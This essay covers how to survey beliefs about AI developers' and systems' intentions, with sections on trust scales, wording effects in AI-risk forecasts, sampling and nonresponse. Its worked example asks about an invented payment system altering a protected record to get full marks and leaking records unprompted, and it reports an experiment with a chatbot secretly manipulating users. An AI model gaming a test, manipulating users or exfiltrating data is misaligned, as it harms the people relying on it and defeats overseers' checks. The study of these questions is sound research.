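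The same researchers distinguish threat from fear. On the theory they use, people become afraid when they perceive a threat and doubt that they can cope with it. A loan applicant whose bank uses AI to make decisions isn't afraid of the computer, but may well be afraid of being refused. In their data, the threat ratings for each function had a small effect on reported fear (standardised coefficients of 0.13 to 0.20). They contrast their scale with an older one by Liang and Lee. It asked respondents how afraid they were of "artificial intelligence" in general, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots that replace workers, and of people trusting AI to do work. A total score across those four items could reflect fear of unemployment as easily as fear of a hostile machine.

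Mayer's three beliefs appear by name in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 12,000 Americans. For ability, respondents said whether they believed AI would produce accurate output. The benevolence item was "I believe that AI will have a positive effect on most people", and the integrity item was about whether AI would be safe and secure to use.

The benevolence item is about effects. Someone who considers AI a tool with no intentions could strongly agree with it, and so could someone who thinks greedy companies happen to make useful products. The integrity item mentions safety, which depends at least as much on ability as on principle. All three items are about AI in general, and the researchers combined them into one index, so we can infer almost nothing about perceived aims from a respondent's score.

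Cheng and colleagues also asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", then used a language model to score how close each answer came to words for warmth and competence. Psychologists count friendly intentions as part of warmth. Between May 2023 and August 2024, warmth scores rose by 41% and competence scores fell by 8%. A single score for favourable opinion would have hidden the fall. But the scoring is crude, as the published examples of answers with positive warmth scores include "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears".

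In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) came closer to what the official needs by measuring trust in AI companies and trust in AI systems separately. They used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. Their company index averages a general question about trust in companies with two more specific ones. The first, about aims, is whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits". The second, about ability, is whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions.

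A "no" to the first of these suggests indifference or worse, and a "no" to the second suggests loss of control. Averaging the two answers hides this difference. The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so someone who is certain that the creators put safety first but cannot control their models averages 4 on the two items, the same as someone who is unsure about both.

The survey's results on government show how much such mixing can matter. Trust in governments, measured with a single question, correlated at −0.28 with support for slowing AI development. When Bullock and colleagues combined that question with two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation fell to −0.05. A reader who saw only the combined index would conclude that trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI development.

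Respondents rated four statements about AI systems of the form "I trust chatbots", none of which define trust. The perceived-risk index consists of four other statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations. Someone could agree with all four because they expect criminals to misuse obedient machines.

Items about "good intentions" come closest to asking directly about aims. They belong to a line of research on trust in technology associated with D. Harrison McKnight. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) drew on that research in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* to create a set of labels for Reddit posts. They defined benevolence as the belief that generative AI acts with good intentions, and malevolence as the belief that it has harmful or malicious intent. Both definitions are about the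 system, and companies appear only as one of six possible reasons for a person's attitude.

Even the label "deception" mixes up aims with errors. It covers both dishonesty and hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods, but a model that invents a court case by mistake isn't trying to deceive anyone. The Reddit posts were mostly about competence, reliability and familiarity, so Reddit users, at least, will probably answer an open question about trust with opinions about how well the product works.

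| Measure | Whom it targets | What it includes about aims | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of AI scale | Systems, by function | Nothing | Threat ratings for twelve kinds of application |
| Trust index in the metaphor study | AI in general | Nothing direct | Accuracy, good effects, safety |
| AIMS trust in companies | Developers | Safety over profits | General trust, control of all versions |
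| AIMS trust in AI | Systems | Nothing explicit | General trust in four kinds of system |
| AIMS perceived risk | Systems | Nothing | Extinction and three kinds of harm |
| Reddit trust labels | Systems | Good intentions, malicious intent | Competence, reliability, familiarity and others |

The official could reuse the "good intentions" wording, asking once about the company and once about its system. She would also need a more specific question, because a company can have good intentions towards its users and a reckless plan for carrying them out.

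### Checking that people keep the answers apart

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items hangs together. With k items and an average correlation of r between them, its standardised version is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the AIMS survey, alpha was 0.76 for trust in companies, 0.90 for trust in AI and 0.88 for perceived risk. On the Threats of AI scale, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 for the individual functions. These values are respectable, but a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. For example, if three questions about aims correlate at 0.8 with one another, three about ability do the same, and each question about aims correlates at only 0.3 with each question about ability, the average correlation is 0.5. Alpha for all six is then 0.86, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would combine aims and ability into a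 single score.

Factor analysis is a better check. It looks for a few underlying attitudes that could explain which answers go together. The official would ask several hundred people six questions about aims and six about ability. She would then compare a model in which one attitude drives all twelve answers with a model in which two related attitudes drive six each. If the second fits clearly better, her respondents probably distinguish aims from ability. Respondents don't always make the distinctions a survey intends. In a pretest with 304 people, Kieslich and colleagues found that respondents could not tell "perceiving" from "identifying" as functions of AI, so the researchers merged the two. The final four-function model fitted well, although in the lending group two of the recognition items also behaved partly like prediction items.

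Two attitudes can be distinguishable and still overlap so much that separate scores add little. A common test for this kind of overlap, the Fornell-Larcker test of discriminant validity, requires each factor to explain a larger share of the variance in its own items than it shares with any other factor. The shared variance is the square of the correlation between the two factors. The weakest factor on the Threats of AI scale explained 60% of the variance in its items, so it would have failed if it had correlated above about 0.77 with another. The factors for all four functions passed in all three fields.

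Bullock and colleagues report enough figures to run a rough version of the same test. Trust in companies and trust in AI correlated at 0.67. Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, and the usual correction, dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas, raises this one to about 0.81. The two attitudes would then share about 66% of their variance, while a single factor explains only about 48% of the variance in the three company items. By this standard, trust in AI companies is not clearly distinct from trust in AI. Perceived risk is much easier to separate from trust. After the same correction, it correlates at about −0.48 with either kind of trust and shares 23% of its variance with each.

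Some of the survey's other results favour measuring trust in AI separately from trust in companies. Bullock and colleagues used trust, perceived risk and demographic variables to predict support for bans on advanced AI. An increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI went with a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in support for bans, while trust in companies was not a significant predictor. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor than either, with a coefficient of 0.59. On balance, if the official asks about trust in general terms, many people will probably give a developer and its system similar scores. Questions about particular conduct might distinguish the two better.

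She may also want to compare groups, or compare a company's score with its system's, but the items must work the same way for everything she compares. People might take "well-intentioned" to mean "puts safety before profit" for a company but only "not evil" for a machine. A higher average for the machine would then mean very little. Kieslich and colleagues tested for this problem across medicine, hiring and lending, and could compare averages only after letting one decision-making item ("preset") have a different baseline in each field.

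### Varying capability and intent in an experiment

Correlations cannot show what would happen to a person's estimate of intent if only the capability changed. To find out, the official can write four versions of a short description and give each to a random quarter of her respondents. In two versions, testers found that a system can break into a bank's network, and in the other two they found that it nearly always fails. Within each pair, one version adds that the system regularly tried to break in without being asked, and the other adds that it never did.

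If respondents keep the two beliefs separate, a change in capability should not change their estimates of intent. But the estimates may change even if respondents aren't confused, because they may infer that a company that trained a model to hack probably wants to use it for hacking. To prevent this inference, all four descriptions could say that the developer was training the system for ordinary programming.

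The same experiment tests Singer's formula. Suppose the descriptions move both the estimated capability and the estimated probability of a hostile aim between 10% and 80%. The product is 1% when both are low, 8% when only one is high, and 64% when both are high. A hostile aim should therefore add 7 percentage points to the perceived threat of a weak system and 56 points to that of a strong one. If it adds about the same amount to each, respondents are adding the two estimates instead of multiplying them, or reacting to anything that sounds bad.

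*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about a chatbot's aims can also affect other judgements about it. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some saw an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without it, and they rated the chatbot as less well-intentioned, less ethical and less reliable.

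The fall in perceived reliability could be a halo effect, in which one bad quality makes people judge everything else more harshly. But it is also a reasonable conclusion, since advice from someone with a hidden agenda is less reliable. Smith and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's competence independently, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. The official could test for a halo effect by asking about a task where the hidden agenda is irrelevant, such as adding up figures. If people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulative also doubt its arithmetic, that would suggest a halo effect.

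### Whether distrust is just low trust

Many questionnaires treat distrust as the bottom end of a trust scale. Pessianzadeh and colleagues follow a different tradition, in which distrust is active suspicion, an expectation of bad behaviour, rather than a mere absence of trust. Someone has neither trust nor distrust in a developer they have never heard of, but may have plenty of both in one whose products they have used for years.

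The evidence cited to show that trust and distrust are distinct varies in strength. One finding is that trust generally increases people's intention to use something and distrust reduces it, but the same would be true if they were opposite ends of a single scale. The finding that they rely on different processes in the brain supports the distinction more directly, although different processes could still produce answers that lie along one scale.

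Their own labels don't settle the question either. Five annotators read each post and marked it as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Of the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed, only a quarter got the same label from all five. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some posts were marked "both", but a writer can like a chatbot's fluency and complain about its mistakes, and each of those judgements could still fit on a single scale.

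The dispute disappears for a well-defined event. If a developer will either keep its promise by a given date or break it, someone who gives 70% to the first outcome has to give 30% to the second. Researchers can't assume that attitude questions work like this. The AIMS survey included one statement in favour of regulation that slows AI down and one against it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.90 with the first and 3.40 with the second. If people had treated the statements as exact opposites, the averages would have added up to 8, but they add up to 8.30. The gap is small, but it shows how the way people use the scale can produce a difference between positive and negative items, even if they don't hold two separate attitudes.

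Distrust does deserve its own question when judging motives, because a developer without goodwill isn't necessarily hostile. The official can ask how likely the company is to protect her department's interests at some cost to itself, ignore them, or deliberately act against them, with the three answers adding up to 100%. Two colleagues might both put the first at 20%. If one gives 75% to "ignore" and the other gives 75% to "act against", she could reasonably sign a strict contract if she accepts the first colleague's estimates, but should not sign anything if she accepts the second's.

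## Wording the questions and the answer scales

People who divide 100% among "protect", "ignore" and "act against" to describe a company's motives might answer differently if the official changed the options or asked for something other than percentages. She can measure this with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings of the same question. If the halves differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. The best evidence of this kind about AI comes from forecasts of its progress and dangers, so applying it to questions about aims takes some guesswork.

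### What wording has done to forecasts about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Earlier surveys in the series had also found later estimates when the periods were fixed. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

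A gap like this would matter for a promise too. Suppose respondents given one wording see a 50% chance that a developer will break its promise within 17 years, while those given the other see a 50% chance within 34 years. If the chance of a breach is the same every year, the first answer implies an 18% chance of a breach during a five-year contract, and the second implies 10%. The official should ask directly for the probability of a breach during the contract, because she needs that number.

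Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. In the aggregate forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but did not have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, about 70 years later. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, carried out the next one in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its dates were 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

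The two questions differed in more than one word, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of saying "occupations". Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

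An official who asks people to recall a company's worst decision before asking them to judge its aims is using a similar sequence. She should ask the general question first, or randomise the order and compare the answers. She also can't assume that her respondents treat "puts safety before profit" and "would give up revenue to prevent a serious accident" as equivalent just because she does.

Pooling the answers doesn't solve the problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the tasks and occupations questions and gets a median date of 2073. That would be a good estimate only if one question makes people answer too early and the other too late.

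A third way of asking can help. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of their paper that they also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the tasks question and far from the 93 years from the occupations question. The official could likewise compare people's stated probability for an aim with the probability she calculates by applying Bayes' rule to their own table of indicators. If the two differed widely, she would have reason not to rely on either alone, though she still wouldn't know which to believe.

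Some changes in wording make little difference. Grace and colleagues added an example about biased models to their definition of AI safety research, and it had no detectable effect on how much 1,329 respondents wanted such research to be prioritized. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. It concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to wording, which seems fair.

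But answers to the question with the 10% median were inconsistent with answers to a broader question. The 1,321 respondents asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similar disaster gave a mean of 16.2%. The 661 asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause it gave a mean of 19.4%. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. If so, people could give a higher probability to a developer breaking its promise "to please investors" than to its breaking the promise for any reason.

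The official also needs identical wording if she wants to follow opinion over time. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the next survey, but the answers to two wordings in 2023 differed by at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the general extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and replaced the blank space for a number with a set of ranges. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The audience was self-selected, which probably explains much of the difference, but nobody can work out how much the new wording or the ranges contributed.

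### Very small probabilities

The largest known wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues on the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters estimated global risks. In an accompanying survey, college graduates estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity. Their median estimate was 5% on one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower, on another that gave example odds of unlikely events. If these were the probabilities of a hostile aim that would cost a government department $1 billion, the expected losses would be $50 million and about $67.

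The two versions differed in their examples and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued about which difference mattered more. One wrote that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while one in a thousand feels high. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and the forecasters were more used to probabilities.

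That is plausible, but half as many orders of magnitude would still be a factor of nearly 900. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either the specialists or the forecasters. This suggests that their opinions were firm, but an answer scale can still sway people who resist an argument.

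This matters most for the official's survey questions about hostile aims, since many people will consider such aims very unlikely. With a large sample, she could separate the two effects by randomly assigning a quarter of the respondents to each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples. With thirty experts she can't do that, and should probably leave the examples out. She should also avoid a slider that moves in whole percentage points. Someone whose estimate is 0.2% would have to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is five times that estimate.

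### Vague words and fifty-fifty

Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits, such as acting to gain power, and had respondents rate the chance that "at least some" of the most advanced AI systems would show each one in 2043. If there are 50 such systems and each independently has a 2% chance of having a trait, the chance that at least one has it is 64%. Someone worried about any dangerous system anywhere needs that figure, while an official buying one system needs the 2%.

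The same survey asked whether users would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of "typical" systems in 2028, and the median answer was "unlikely". It also asked whether "at least some" systems in 2043 would be trustworthy about explaining their actions, and the median answer was "even chance". The later date and the weaker quantifier both make a yes more likely, so the two answers don't show how much progress people expected. The statement "AI companies put profit first" is also hard to interpret because it could mean one company, most of them or all.

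Words for probability are also ambiguous. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 30% considered it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% considered it "somewhat plausible". A researcher who thinks the chance is 15% could reasonably choose either answer.

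Grace and colleagues reduced this problem by printing ranges next to some of their labels, so that "even chance" meant roughly 40–60%. But "unlikely" covered 10–40%, and the odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%. If the official would sign a contract at 15% and refuse at 35%, the label doesn't help her decide. She should ask for a number when she wants evidence about a developer. If she only wants to describe public opinion, labels with ranges may be good enough, and people who dislike numbers may find them easier.

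Numbers can be ambiguous too, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Suppose 70 out of 100 respondents give a developer a 10% chance of breaking its promise, and the other 30 write 50% because they know nothing about the company. The mean is 22%, though everyone who had a view answered 10%. An "I have no idea" option would catch some of these answers, but it would also let people avoid a hard question. The official could instead ask everyone who answers 50% whether they think the outcomes are equally likely or have no basis for judging. She should leave the answers that have no basis out of her estimate and report them separately.

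### Lists of motives

A list of motives suggests to respondents what the official thinks is worth considering. If it offers only profit, power and fame, a respondent who believes that the company's leaders mainly want to stay ahead of China can't say so. Using an open question rather than a prompt can greatly change what people seem to care about. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, as Portfolio notes, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, while 51% of those in the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a probability of at least 10%. The samples differed, and a person can consistently give that probability while naming something else as their main worry, but either figure alone would give a reader a very incomplete picture.

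Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the AI Impacts extinction question is leading. The 2023 data provide some support for this. When respondents divided 100% among possible effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The same respondents' means for the three direct questions about extinction ranged from 14% to 19%. The medians hardly differed, so the format mainly affected the higher answers. But this doesn't prove that the direct questions exaggerate, since people dividing 100% among several boxes may put something in each simply because it is there.

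The official can start by asking a small group an open question and build her list of options from their replies. In the main survey she should randomise the order of the options and include "something else", with space to write. She then has to choose how people will answer.

The simplest format is to have respondents pick one motive, but this discards how likely they think each motive is. If three hundred respondents all think a company is 55% likely to put profit first and 45% likely to put safety first, they will all pick profit, and the result will look like certainty.

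Asking respondents to rate each motive separately, rather than divide 100% among them, allows motives to coexist. A respondent might be 90% sure that the leaders want to prevent accidents, 90% sure that they want to make money, and 70% sure that they want to beat their rivals. These answers total 250%, which is fine because the leaders can want all three. If the answers must total 100%, the respondent has to scale them down to 36%, 36% and 28%. Someone reading the results would then think the respondent doubts that the leaders care about accidents.

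Probabilities have to add up to 100% only when exactly one of the options must be true. The question "Which of these aims would the leaders protect if they could protect only one?" has a single answer, provided that the options include "no consistent order". The official can therefore ask people for a separate probability that each motive is present, and then ask them to divide 100% among the possible answers to this question.

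Even then, "60% safety, 40% profit" could mean that the respondent is fairly confident that safety comes first, or that the leaders' motives are mixed, with safety slightly ahead. Asking "How likely is it that safety would come first?" makes the second reading less natural. The number of boxes also affects the answers. A respondent with no opinion might give 33% to each of safety, lead and profit. If the official splits profit into "revenue" and "share price", the same person might give 25% to each of the four, which raises the total for profit from 33% to 50%. She can test for this by giving the split list to half the sample.

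Results can also be misreported after everyone has answered correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed each of several scenarios. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticised this, and the institute corrected it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that exactly 23% of a panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. If the official plans to use a panel to judge a developer's aims, she has to decide whether to ask for the expected share of votes or the probability of a majority, and report the result as the one she asked for.

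### Testing the questions before using them

In a cognitive interview, a respondent answers a draft question and explains their reasoning. The interviewer asks them to put the question in their own words, to say whom they had in mind by "the company", and to explain why they gave 30% and not 10% or 60%. A respondent who says "30%, because their last model was full of bugs" is judging the company's ability rather than its intentions. If the answer is "well, they're a business", the respondent may be applying a general rule to a company they know nothing about.

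Ten interviews will usually find the common misunderstandings. If one person in five misreads a question, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 89%. The chance is only 40% for a mistake that one person in twenty makes, so the official should also look for odd patterns in a larger pilot. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing or other inputs. They got far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question, which a few interviews could have checked.

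Interviews show how people understand a question, but measuring how much a different wording would change the average answer takes a split-ballot experiment. A small experiment can miss sizeable effects. The answers to the extinction questions had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points. With a similar spread and 150 people in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of 5 points. The official should save the experiment for changes that might make a large difference, such as adding examples or splitting an option.

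### Six questions about one developer

Suppose the official's department is considering Clerk, a system that processes payments, from an invented developer called Northmere. She surveys people from January 11 to January 22, 2027, and gives them all the same dated fact sheet. She also records the date of each answer, because news can arrive while a survey is open. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, but METR added a new model on May 8, before the survey closed. If anyone answers exactly 50%, the official asks whether they mean "equally likely" or "no idea".

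1. "Suppose that Northmere has the top model on the ranking named in the fact sheet on April 1, 2027, and that the named testing laboratory reports between April 2 and September 30 that a new Northmere model exceeds the hacking threshold in version 2.0 of Northmere's safety policy. How likely is it that Northmere will sell access to that model by December 31, 2027, without the named auditor's approval?" People answer from 0% to 100%, with decimals allowed. Northmere's product page and the auditor's published letters settle the question, and the official cancels it if either condition fails. Specifying the version stops Northmere from changing the question by editing its policy, and "sell access" prevents a dispute over whether a pause in training counts.

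2. The second question is identical, except that a rival has the top model on April 1. The answer scale, deadline and sources stay the same, and the official can score at most one of the two. Asking both shows whether people expect Northmere to be careful only while it leads, and the early ranking date keeps a delay by Northmere from deciding which question applies.

3. "Northmere delayed Clerk's release in December 2026. How likely is it that each of these was a reason: preventing accidents, avoiding lawsuits, pleasing investors, something else?" Each reason gets its own answer from 0% to 100%, and the form says that the total need not be 100%. A panel of nine will vote yes or no on each reason by March 31, 2029, using documents made public by the end of 2028, and a majority decides. This format allows people to believe that Northmere had several motives. The date keeps them from answering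 about its reputation in general.

4. "The same panel will decide which aim Northmere's chief executive and board would have protected in 2027 if they could have protected only one. How likely is a majority for each of these: safety, its lead over rivals, profit, no consistent order?" A fifth option is "no majority", and the answers must add up to 100%. The panel votes by the same date and on the same documents. Naming the chief executive and board stops people from answering about the engineers, and asking about a majority avoids confusing a probability with a share of votes.

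5. "Version 4.2 of Clerk, with our department's tools and instructions, will do 200 test runs in which it can get full marks only by altering a payment record that a stated rule protects. In how many will it alter the record? In how many of another 200 will it do so if full marks are guaranteed?" People give two whole numbers from 0 to 200, and the testing laboratory's report, due on June 30, 2027, settles both. Counting the runs removes the ambiguity of "sometimes" and "at least some". The fact sheet says that Clerk altered the record in 50 out of 50 runs when told to, so a low answer shouldn't reflect doubts about its ability.

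6. "How likely is it that, between February 1 and December 31, 2027, Clerk will send one of our records outside the department when no person has told or tricked it to?" People answer as a percentage, and anyone who believes the chance is below 1% can write "1 in" followed by a number. A random half of them see examples of other small risks. The department's outside security auditor settles the question in a report due on March 31, 2028. The answer scale leaves room for very small probabilities, and the two halves show how far the examples move them. Excluding leaks that a person caused keeps fear of criminals out of the answer, though a confirmed leak could still be a malfunction and not something Clerk was trying to do.

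## Choosing whom to ask

No single group can give good answers to all six questions about Northmere. Even an engineer who knows the board well has probably never watched Clerk process a government department's payments.

| Group | What its members can know | What may bias their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | How leaders treated earlier warnings, unpublished test results | Shares, loyalty, grudges, confidentiality duties |
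| Academic researchers | How such systems work and fail | Developers' grants and job offers, attachment to a theory |
| Officials | Incident reports, private talks with the company | Their department's past decisions, reliance on the company's account |
| Skilled forecasters | How often similar promises have held | Reading the same few public sources |
| Users | How the system behaves in ordinary work | The people it let down may have stopped using it |
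| General public | What the news covers, their own dealings with AI products | Feelings about technology companies in general |

A financial interest could bias an estimate in either direction. An engineer with shares in the company might play down a danger that would frighten customers, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful.

People can also be experts in the wrong subject. Grace and colleagues concede that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. One such factor is a board's willingness to lose money. The official can reduce this problem by asking people only about what they know, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where panelists rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

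### Lists, panels, quotas and nominations

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher picks people to invite, so anyone missing from it can't be asked. For Northmere's staff, the obvious frame is the payroll, but only Northmere has it, and employees may be less frank in a survey their employer forwards.

A list of current staff also leaves out the people who quit in protest. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left because he thought the AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees doubt its leaders, and 100 of the doubters leave. The share of doubters among the staff falls from 30% to 22%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The official should try to include everyone who worked there at any time in the past two years.

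To survey the general public, she can pay for a probability panel. A survey company draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a nearly complete list and asks the people it reaches to answer surveys regularly. Because the company knows each person's chance of selection, it can calculate how much luck in the draw might have shifted the results.

A quota sample is cheaper. The survey company accepts volunteers until it has the right number of women, of people over 60 and so on. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) recruited a similar sample of 3,242 Americans through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The sample roughly matched the country in age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone in it had chosen to do small online tasks for money. Such people may well use AI more than other Americans do, and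 matching on age can't correct for that.

When there is no list, for example of people who have negotiated with Northmere, the official can use expert nomination, asking a few knowledgeable people to name others. Nominators tend to name people they get on with, so she should start with people who disagree about the company and limit how many names each can put forward.

Vague eligibility rules are also a problem. According to Playtech, the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey had published or contributed to papers on AI, and unreviewed papers counted. Very many people fit that description, and even if the 103 had been a random sample of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

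### How AI Impacts recruited its researchers

AI Impacts used a proper sampling frame for its 2023 survey. It looked for contact details for everyone who had recently published in one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal) and wrote individually to about 20,000 people. Of those it contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part. It announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each, roughly $100,000 in total. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people who worry about catastrophe would have no special reason to accept.

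A response rate of 15% is fairly normal. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%.

The next wave did slightly worse. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less and less in the six venues. More reminders would not have fixed this, since people who don't publish there were never on the list. This gap is bad for the official because the missing researchers are the most likely to have seen a developer's leaders choose between safety and speed.

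### Did the worried reply more often?

If researchers who fear AI were more likely to take part, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts checked the 2023 data for this bias in several ways. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

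It also looked up details about many of the people who had not replied. Women took part at 66% of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for this group's lower participation would make the field look more worried.

The most persuasive check used a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", a group unlikely to include campaigners, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal.

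Critics quoted by Scientific American raise other concerns, about the survey's questions, sample and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face didn't reply because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and she objects that the sampling frame left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about the dangers of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best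 pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

The funding would affect who took part only if people recognised the organisation, and AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. Dietterich's refusal is harder to dismiss. He had thought about the subject and declined because of his opinion of it, so a check on respondents who had barely thought about it can't detect people like him.

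AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents avoided the survey for reasons connected with their opinions, though it considers this unlikely. In the later wave, 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If a tenth of the non-respondents were refusers who would all have answered below 10%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the figure for the whole list would be 46%. If refusers made up 30% of the non-respondents, it would be 37%.

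### The worst case, and how to narrow it

Those figures depend on a guess about people who never answered. Without any guess, the calculation is short. If a tenth of those invited respond, and 51% of them give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, these worried respondents make up 5.1% of everyone invited. The other 90% might all have answered below 10%, or all at or above it. The share among everyone invited therefore lies somewhere between

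0.1 × 0.51 = 5.1% and 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 = 95.1%.

The 51% is based on 1,489 answers, which gives a usual margin of error of only 2.5 percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled. The width of the worst-case range equals the proportion of people who didn't respond. Inviting another 20,000 people at the same response rate would leave the range 90 points wide, whereas a survey of 50 people in which 40 answer has a range of only 20 points.

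The extremes are implausible. If the share among non-respondents is within 20 points of the share among respondents, the range for everyone shrinks to 33–69%. The official needs evidence for this assumption and can get it in three common ways.

**Early and late responders.** People who answer only after the last reminder almost didn't answer, so they may resemble those who never did. If 55% of the earliest responders and 45% of the latest were worried, she would expect a figure below 45% among people who never responded. She can learn something from this about people like Mitchell, who are busy, but little about people like Dietterich, who would ignore any number of reminders.

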